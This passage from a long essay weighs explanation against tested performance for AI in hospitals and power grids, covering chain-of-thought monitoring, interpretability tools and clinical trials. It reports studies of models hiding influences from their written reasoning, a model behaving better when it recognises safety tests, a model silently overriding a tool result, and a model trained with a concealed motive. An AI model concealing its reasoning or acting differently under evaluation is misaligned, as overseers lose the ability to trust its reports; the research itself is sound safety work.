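A hospital can measure accuracy by splitting a sample of answers into separate claims and having clinicians compare each claim with the cited passage. It should also count claims without citations, or a model could score well by citing only what is easy to support. The result depends on both the model and the search software, so the hospital needs to repeat the check when either changes.

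### Explanations for different patients

Patients may also receive explanations of different quality. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 scenarios in hiring, credit, law and medical triage. Each scenario stated a decision, and the model had to justify it for two people who differed only in a characteristic such as sex, race or religion, usually signalled by a name.

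On average, the explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and gave about one more reason. Explanations for people with Muslim names gave 1.5 fewer reasons than those for people with Christian names. The average differences between racial groups and between age groups in length, tone and number of reasons were not statistically significant.

Veldanda also reports significant disparities on every measure, but those results count only the size of each difference, not which group did better. Any two texts differ somewhat in length, so the average size of the difference is always above zero. The study would have needed to compare two names from the same group to separate bias from ordinary variation. The evidence for medicine is even more limited, because only one of the 20 triage scenarios concerned religion. A hospital could run a better version of this test on its own triage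 software by using several names per group and comparing the averages.

An explanation that conceals why a patient was treated differently is a bigger problem than a short one. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), the patient's sex strongly affected models' answers on a difficult diagnosis task, but its influence almost never appeared in their reasoning. Sex can be a legitimate factor in a diagnosis, but a doctor reading reasoning that omits it cannot judge whether it was legitimate in that case.

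### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Defenders of the chain of thought reply that most failures occur on questions the model could answer without it. If a task is too hard to do in one step, the model has to work it out in writing, so the writing shows reasoning it actually used. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and tested it on Google's Gemini models.

Dhoot's *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* extended the test to 11 models from six families. A simple hint states the wrong answer. A complex hint says, for example, that the answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the remainder when 26 is divided by 4 is 2, so the hint points to C. Models often followed simple hints without saying so. They secretly followed complex hints hardly more often than they would have chosen the same answer without a hint.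 When they did use a complex hint, they generally wrote out the calculation.

The result is encouraging but has limits. The models may have ignored complex hints because decoding them took too much effort, which would be weak evidence of candour. The tasks that require written working also vary by model. Dhoot found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply long numbers without it, while most of the other models could not. The paper version, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), found no correlation between how much a model needed its reasoning and how often it disclosed a hint. Models frequently disclosed hints they could have used without mentioning them, and later training could remove that habit.

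The diagnosis task shows another limit. The models needed their chains of thought to reach a diagnosis, but the patient's sex could influence them without their writing anything down. So it matters whether the model has to work out the particular factor in writing, not just whether the case is hard.

By this test, a chain of thought should be informative when a model calculates a dose from a patient's weight and kidney function, or works out the order of events from several weeks of notes. A pharmacist can check the arithmetic, and a wrong kidney value would normally appear in it. The same should hold when a language model plans a sequence of switching actions on a power grid and has to calculate the load on each line after every step. Stronger models may do more of this reasoning without writing it out, so a hospital or grid operator would have to test its own model with the written reasoning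 turned off.

The chain of thought is much less informative about quick judgements. A model needs little reasoning to choose a common drug for high blood pressure, agree with a diagnosis the doctor has already suggested, or recommend the switching action an operator said she preferred. It can be swayed towards an answer and then write sensible reasons for it.

### When users see only a summary

Many users never see the chain of thought itself. Redwood Research notes that Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, along with all the GPT and Gemini models it tested, return only a summary of their reasoning. Its results for these models therefore describe the summaries. If a summary omits the hint, nobody outside the company can tell whether the reasoning omitted it too.

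Young's study suggests that much of a model's reasoning can be missing from the text a user reads. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the 12 models' chains of thought but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A final answer is not the same as a summary of the reasoning, but both leave out most of the original text.

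A hospital's legal record is weaker when it contains only a summary of the model's reasoning. A logged summary proves what the doctor was able to read, which matters if a court asks whether she acted reasonably. But it is poor evidence of what the model did, because an investigator who doesn't have the reasoning itself can't delete a step and see whether the recommendation changes. The AI Act doesn't solve this problem, since Article 12 doesn't expressly require anyone to log reasoning text.

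A hospital can avoid the problem by running a model with public weights, which lets it store the full chain of reasoning. If it rents a model instead, it can ask for a contract that requires the supplier to keep the original reasoning for as long as the patient's record is kept and to release it after an incident.

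## The case for examining what happens inside the model

Even a complete chain of thought is only text that the model wrote, and a patient's sex can change a diagnosis without being mentioned in it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore study the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) describes the hope that people could read those computations and explain an output by what caused it, instead of relying on an approximation of the model or on the model's own account.

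Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compares the goal of examining a model's internals to an MRI scan that would reveal the model's faults. He also calls opacity a "legal blocker" in some fields, such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires explainable decisions. An accurate description of a model's computation would come close to the account of the procedure "actually applied" that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires, but someone would still have to explain it in terms the affected person could understand.

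At the time, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and Amodei bet that a true "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years. The company has a commercial motive, since it hopes interpretability will give it an advantage in industries that value explanations. Even so, Amodei advised governments not to mandate such scans yet, because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do.

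### From activations to features

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single number rarely has one meaning, because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, the units that produce many of these numbers. Each concept involves many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that engineers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of features. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ, which is a list of numbers as long as x, and a strength aᵢ, which is zero for most features at any moment. In a common version, training minimises

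‖x − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The first term measures how much of x the features fail to reproduce. The second penalises descriptions that use many features or strong ones.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with the values (2.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder had learned three directions: (0.6, 0.8) for pregnancy, (1, 0) for high blood pressure and (0, 1) for liver disease. Two descriptions reproduce the activations exactly:

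- 2 × pregnancy + 1 × high blood pressure, with a total strength of 3
- 2.2 × high blood pressure + 1.6 × liver disease, with a total strength of 3.8

The penalty favours the first, which is a reasonable guess about what the model represents, but the simplest description is not guaranteed to be the right one.

Researchers, or another AI system, label each of the autoencoder's features by reading the passages in which the feature is active. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

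### Linking features to an answer

A list of features shows what information is present at one point in the model, but not which of it affects the answer. To find that out, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another on the way from the prompt to the next token:

1. They train a replacement for the parts of the model that process information within each token. It imitates those parts using features like those of a sparse autoencoder.
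2. They run a prompt and record where the replacement's results differ from the original's. These differences enter the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
3. They calculate each feature's direct influence on later features by multiplying its strength by the weight of the connection. A feature with a strength of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 adds 2 to the next feature's input.
4. They delete the nodes and connections that matter least. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes at the cost of a fifth of the explained behaviour.
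5. They intervene in the original model by weakening or strengthening a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The interventions are essential because the attribution graph describes the replacement model, not the original. For a small test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in only 50 percent of cases, on a test that excluded the easiest tokens. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs identical for the prompt under study, but the two models may still compute them differently. An attribution graph is therefore also a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection to imitations applies to it. Interventions answer part of that objection because they show how the original model responds.

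### A diagnosis the model had not yet named

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The prompt asks which one other symptom to check for, and the model answers "visual disturbances".

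Visual disturbances and the model's second choice, protein in the urine, are both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, yet features for it were active before the model answered. According to the graph, the pregnancy features contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure features. The preeclampsia features in turn strengthened features for visual problems and protein in the urine. Features for a competing diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disease, were also active.

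When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. Changing the internal diagnosis changed the answer, which is better evidence of a cause than a heatmap or a written rationale can provide. The model's rationale also named preeclampsia, so in this case its explanation was right about the diagnosis.

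The method was less successful with a man who had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and wrote that this could point to a more acute, life-threatening heart condition. The swollen ankles strengthened the graph's features for heart failure. The graph also contained features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, but none of the listed symptoms strengthened them much. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was using chest pain to distinguish the two conditions, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome had influenced the answer. If a doctor asked the model why it had chosen that question, it would give a clear answer, but the graph could not confirm that the answer was true.

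Graphs can also explain some errors. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one that he did not write. Features that normally indicate a familiar subject were active and weakened other features that lead the model to say it cannot answer. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A medical model might invent a citation for the same reason, and a doctor who checked it would learn that it was false but not why the model had invented it.

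### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those examples, the graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The medical prompts mostly described textbook cases, and the researchers warn against using their results to justify trusting medical answers without human experts.

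Some of the gaps come from the method's design. It takes the model's attention weights as given, so it does not explain why the model draws on some words and not others. A graph might show that the potassium reading had no influence on a drug recommendation, but it could not explain why not. Each graph also covers only one token, so an answer that contains a drug, a dose and a warning needs several graphs. Even after step 4, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

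Other organisations can at least check the method. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a set of replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three smaller groups.

### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect prompts from users who want to cause harm. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, much as logistic regression does with a patient's readings. They trained both on activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on datasets and ways of bypassing a model's safeguards that were not in the training data.

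The probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single feature could fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar data. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations had an AUC 0.048 lower than one trained on the activations themselves, so the reconstruction had lost information that the task needed. Further training on conversations narrowed the gap only to 0.039.

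*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) similarly found that the autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but that adding them to simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

Defenders of autoencoders dispute how much these results show. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, says such experiments do not test whether autoencoders represent concepts crisply. Smith and colleagues concede that "harmful intent" may be a vague mixture of concepts that even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that autoencoders may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones.

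Smith and colleagues found a flaw in their own data by examining sparse autoencoder features. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected the data before running the comparison, so the probe that outperformed the autoencoders also benefited from the correction. The flaw resembles the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, although *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods could find similar flaws.

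Medical investigators can test a suspected cause by replaying the case, without any autoencoder, but replaying it cannot give them a list of possible causes.

### The turn to narrower goals

By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls that goal "far out of reach" and says the approximation error of methods like sparse autoencoders "shows no signs of going away". It also says that when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate. An intervention that changes nothing therefore does not prove that the disabled part was irrelevant.

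The team now chooses tasks with measurable results and tries the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model misbehaved in 0 percent of the existing safety tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them as tests. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it during the tests. This partly suppressed the recognition, and misbehaviour rose to roughly 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction.

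The example supports a more modest version of Amodei's hope, since researchers found a serious fault in a safety assessment despite their very incomplete understanding of the model. It is weaker evidence that a model's decisions can be explained, because the subtraction changed the model's behaviour without showing why the model gave any particular answer.

### Putting activations into words

Several newer methods skip the labelling of features and describe activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy receives the activations from a single token and writes a short description. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. The researchers measure success as

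1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average)

where both errors are average squared differences from the true activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and theirs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not measure whether a description is true. In early experiments, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude. The finished system still makes false claims about the prompt at a substantial rate, such as quoting phrases that are not in it. Its statements about general themes are more reliable than its details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true. Readers can catch errors about the prompt by reading it, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

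Researchers can partly check a description of a model's activations by intervening on them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned that word. The researchers rewrote the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

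Anthropic used the method in its safety assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model used it, which led the researchers to look for faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

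In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. A similar fault in a hospital could lead a model to ignore a drug interaction checker while appearing to report its result. A log would show the mismatch, and this kind of analysis could help explain it.

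Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports how often the descriptions indicated that Claude had recognised a test. They did so in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive behaviour during coding, although the model never said it had recognised the test. They also did so on 26 percent of problems in a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that such figures are useful for comparing tests but do not measure the true rate. The comparison is troubling for a notified body, because a medical model that recognised an assessment might behave better in it than on a ward.

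To measure how well the method finds hidden causes, the researchers had an AI agent investigate a model that Marks and colleagues had trained in an earlier study to pursue a concealed motive. Without access to the training data, the agent identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the new method and in less than 3 percent without it. The method clearly helped, but the agent still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts.

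An activation oracle answers specific questions about a model's activations, such as whether they encode that a patient is pregnant. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that these oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10 percent in either direction. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle can also have a blind spot for a particular concept and fail to report it even when it is present, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). If an auditor asks about a patient's sex and the oracle reports no sign of it, the auditor therefore cannot conclude that the model ignored it.

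Work on medicine itself is at an earlier stage. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2026) mapped where five models store knowledge about ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. In Llama 3.3 70B, most medical knowledge was in the first half of the layers. A map this coarse could help an engineer decide where to look, but it cannot explain why a model made a particular recommendation.

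### What a hospital or notified body could do today

All these methods need the model's activations, and nearly all need its weights, so a hospital that rents a model would depend on the supplier to run the analysis. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement between a medical software company and its model supplier, which could cover this analysis.

A hospital that runs an open model has more options. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes free software for building attribution graphs and running interventions, which its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers a public tool that describes activations from one layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The tool carries a warning that its descriptions can be incorrect. Real patient notes should not be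 entered into a public demonstration, but Anthropic has released the code and several trained versions, so a hospital could run them on its own computers.

Staff time is a tighter limit. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person usually understands a successful graph within one to two hours, and that validation can take longer. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones and only a quarter succeed, each useful explanation takes four to eight hours before validation. A hospital could spend that time after a patient's death but not on every prescription. Few hospitals employ anyone who could do the work.

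Describing activations in words needs less expertise but a great deal of computing. The software generates hundreds of tokens per activation. At 300 tokens each, describing a single layer's activations across a 3,000-token prompt would take 900,000 tokens, far more than investigators could realistically read. They therefore have to choose a few positions and may miss the ones that mattered. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the 50 sampled positions often missed the relevant passage.

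A notified body is better placed than a doctor to use such evidence, because it assesses a product before sale and has no patient waiting. It could ask the provider to investigate a few serious errors and show that interventions confirm the suspected causes. The body should give little weight to a search that finds nothing, because Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant likelihood that their method would miss a computation important to safety.

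The methods do not apply to every critical system. Epic's current sepsis model consists of decision trees, which have no activations to study. The small neural network from the grid study has them, and an engineer with its weights could record the activations of all 512 hidden units and disable any of the units in simulation. She would still need to work out what each unit, or combination of units, represents.

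When the model still recommends lisinopril after an investigator supplies the correct potassium reading of 5.6, access to its activations would let her look for a feature that represents high potassium. If the feature is active, she can strengthen it. If the recommendation then changes, the model represented the high potassium but gave it too little weight. If she finds no such feature, the model may have misread the number, or the autoencoder may not have learned a feature for high potassium. She could train a probe on other patients' readings to help distinguish these explanations, and would then have to confirm the suspected cause by changing the prompt and running the case again.

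## The case for tested performance instead of explanation

Tracing one recommendation through a model's activations takes hours and often fails, but a hospital can measure how often the recommendations are right without knowing what caused them. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) uses the term "Validation View" for the position that a doctor may use an opaque system's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests set for drugs and devices. Its defenders include the philosopher Alex London (2019) and the medical AI researchers Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021).

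### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

London argues that evidence of what a treatment does is often firmer than the theory of why it works, because knowledge of disease is patchy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and lithium has stabilised patients' moods for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. By contrast, a structural engineer can explain why a bridge will bear a load because the physics is well understood.

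Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. London concludes that a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand how it works exposes patients to missed diagnoses and needless tests, and should have to show a benefit that outweighs those harms.

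London also reinterprets the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. In his view, the model correctly predicted deaths under ordinary care and would become dangerous only if a hospital used it for a different task, deciding who needed intensive care. He would therefore approve a model for a specific decision, much as regulators approve a drug for a specific condition.

One weakness of this reply is that a test on past patients would have confirmed the model's predictions, and a trial that sent home the patients it rated low-risk would have exposed the mistake only by endangering people with asthma. The doctors who read the model found the problem without putting anyone at risk.

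Ghassemi and colleagues add that an explanation of a single output can reassure a doctor without making her patient any safer. Holm reports their concern that a radiologist shown a highlighted patch of lung will assume the model responded to what she noticed there herself. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend explanations, cite a study in which explanation software gave reassuring results even for untrained models. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that doctors may also wrongly dismiss a model because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. A doctor who saw that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk of death might reject a correct prediction.

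### What the tests have to cover

Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers improve a system. But they ask for "thorough and rigorous validation" of systems used on patients, in as many different populations as possible, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't bear more of the harm.

Patients, equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals, so a high score on the developer's own data does not show that a model will work elsewhere. Independent researchers need to test it at hospitals that played no part in its training. They also need separate results by age, sex and ethnicity, since a good average can hide poor performance in a small group. Wong and colleagues checked Epic's current sepsis model this way. Its accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they saw no major disparity beyond that.

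An accurate model may still not help patients, so testing has to compare care with and without it. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* reports on a trial of 76 kidney transplant patients. For half of them, doctors could see an estimate of the risk that the transplant would fail within a year. The researchers hoped this would prompt conversations about treatment after a failure. In that group, 39 percent of patients reported such a conversation, compared with 40 percent in the other group. AI can change care when staff act on it. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes a trial in which AI readings of heart tracings raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6 to 2.1 percent of patients.

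Testing must continue after release, when the alarms themselves can distort the results. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as a sepsis case only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a doctor to do both, the patient may count as a case only because of the alarm, which then looks correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced, so the effect was probably small. A hospital can avoid this distortion by first running a model without showing anyone the scores.

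### A trial in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial is an example of good evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

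| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. Their rate is a better test of screening than the number of cancers found, because some of the cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 20 percent higher with AI, and the whole interval is below that limit. The interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the headline "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's *AI support in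 breast cancer screening* claims more than the trial showed. The same page reports a 44 percent cut in radiologists' reading work. None of these results depends on anyone knowing why the software gave a mammogram its score.

Language models can be tested in the same way. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a language model checking their notes. Clinical officers treat patients after a three-year diploma. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

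The trial therefore did not prove a benefit to patients. Yet an expert panel rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans as better, so a study that measured only those would have reported a success. Treatment failures were so rare that a conclusive trial would need about 139,000 people, one of the researchers told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

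Another problem with comparing language models to drugs is that the models change. The Kenyan trial tested OpenAI's GPT-4o from April 2025, and the company had released newer models by the time the results appeared in 2026. Lithium remains the same substance after a trial, but a hospital that updates its language model is using something the trial did not test.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using Epic's first sepsis model when University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers measured 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. It raised an alarm for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 percent of those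 patients had sepsis.

The gap arose largely because Epic and the Michigan team measured success differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when staff acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues note that the model also used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which would not help the doctor. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded alarms that came after staff had intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the team, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

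*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found a result similar to Michigan's, 0.65, though results differed greatly between hospitals.

This history is evidence against treating a developer's own figures as validation. It otherwise supports London's argument, because outsiders found the failure by measuring performance and needed no explanation of any score. The failed Epic model was also easier to interpret than its tree-based successor, which did better at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But a doctor who had known that antibiotics were among the inputs could have suspected the flaw before her hospital bought the model. A general description of the system would have told her this without explaining each score.

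### The X-ray model that recognised the hospital

A model can also do well on a test by learning the wrong skill. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two US institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two institutions but 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

To find out why, the researchers trained a network to identify which institution an image came from, and it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Heatmaps showed that it relied on the corners of the image, where technicians place a metal marker to distinguish left from right, and these markers differed between hospitals. About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health, so ranking the images by hospital alone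 predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

This is called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it. The external test revealed that something was wrong, and further experiments and an explanation method were needed to suggest what. Defenders of validation can accept this, since they allow developers to use explanations. Shortcuts that exist at every hospital are a harder problem for them. A network like the one Rudin describes, which recognised X-rays from portable machines, could pass external tests at many hospitals and fail only when a hospital started using the machines for every patient. Explanations can also miss such correlations, as Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge.

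### Why a power grid cannot have a clinical trial

Breast screening suits a trial because many thousands of women attend and one or two in every 1,000 develop an interval cancer. Serious grid failures are far rarer. Suppose a switching tool makes n independent recommendations and none causes a blackout. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this record, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

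(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show that fewer than one recommendation in 100,000 causes a blackout, an operator would need about 300,000 recommendations without a blackout. At 20 a day, this would take 41 years, and a significant update to the tool would restart the count.

Random assignment is hardly possible either, because the parts of a grid affect one another and one half cannot serve as an independent comparison for the other. Past accidents are few and unlike each other. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, for example, voltages rose in a cascade that European grid operators had not seen in any earlier blackout on the continental network.

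Engineers therefore start with simulation, where they can run a tool through millions of grid states, remove lines and generators, and search for conditions in which it fails. The results are only as good as the simulator. Before the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working without the operators noticing, and a model of lines and generators would not include that failure. Engineers can then run the tool on live data without acting on its advice, and compare its recommendations with what the operators did.

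A safety envelope, a set of limits that a separate program enforces, reduces the harm from whatever these tests missed. For a switching tool it could work like this:

1. The tool proposes an action.
2. A conventional program calculates the resulting load on every line, then repeats the calculation with each line out of service in turn.
3. If any load would exceed its limit, the program blocks the action.
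4. If the tool's inputs fall outside the range that engineers tested, or it responds too late, control passes to a fallback, such as a fixed procedure or an operator working without the tool.

The argument for safety then rests mainly on the checking program and the fallback, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a neural network. London's contrast between bridges and bodies helps explain why this approach works better for a power grid than for a hospital. A program can use the physics of power flow to calculate what a switching action will do. Hospital software can block a dose above the maximum, but no formula can establish that a diagnosis is right.

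The envelope also has gaps. A faulty sensor can mislead both the tool and the checking program, unless the program has independent measurements. The program cannot enforce a limit that nobody wrote down. The fallback has to take over in time, and operators who have relied on a tool for years may be out of practice.

### One patient, one accident

Test results measure a tool's performance across many cases. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied the model's most serious alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. That rate helps a clinic decide whether to use the tool, but a clinical officer cannot use it to tell whether a particular piece of advice is unsafe or inappropriate.

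Holm considers a woman with breast cancer for whom an opaque system ranks removing both breasts as the best treatment. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate but not why this operation would be better for her than a smaller one, so they cannot weigh the reasons against what matters to her. Holm limits the objection to decisions that doctor and patient make together, and accepts that validation may be enough for some other decisions.

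A doctor who prescribes lithium can't fully explain it either, as a defender could point out, but the doctor can say how much better patients with a particular condition did on it than on another treatment, because drug trials make that comparison. A trial of the AI system would compare following its advice with not following it, averaged over everything it recommends, so the woman would still not know what the evidence was for this operation. An accuracy figure also would not meet the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because it does not show how the system used her data.

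Accident investigators face the same difficulty. If a switching tool fails and a town loses power, knowing that the tool fails once in 100,000 recommendations doesn't explain this failure. London's proposal is useful here because it leads investigators to check whether the grid operator used the tool only for the task and conditions that the tests covered. Even if the operator did, they will still need the log to find out why the tool failed.

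## Do explanations help clinicians and operators catch errors?

Even well-tested systems make mistakes, and both Article 14 of the AI Act and the FDA's exemption for reviewable software rely on users to catch them. Researchers can test whether explanations help by showing people wrong advice with and without an explanation.

### What to measure

A person should follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this appropriate reliance. The switch fraction, a common but cruder measure, is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. It can rise because people are correcting more of their own mistakes or because they are copying more of the AI's. Ratings of trust or satisfaction have the same weakness, because a doctor can be satisfied with the explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

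Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two rates that keep these behaviours apart:

adoption = correct advice adopted / cases where the physician was wrong and the AI was right

resistance = own correct answers kept / cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong

An ideal user would score 100 percent on both. Someone who accepted everything would score 100 percent on adoption and zero on resistance.

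Their experiment also shows why overall accuracy is a poor substitute. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The adoption rate was 64.3 percent, and the resistance rate was 64.6 percent.

In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the model was right, while the reverse was true in 48. Physicians who copied the model every time would have been right 87.5 percent of the time, more often than they actually were, but they would have caught none of the model's errors. An explanation can therefore raise average accuracy just by making people more likely to accept the model's answers, provided the model is right more often than they are.

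### Heatmaps that pointed to the wrong place

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment that tested the legal assumption directly. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure.

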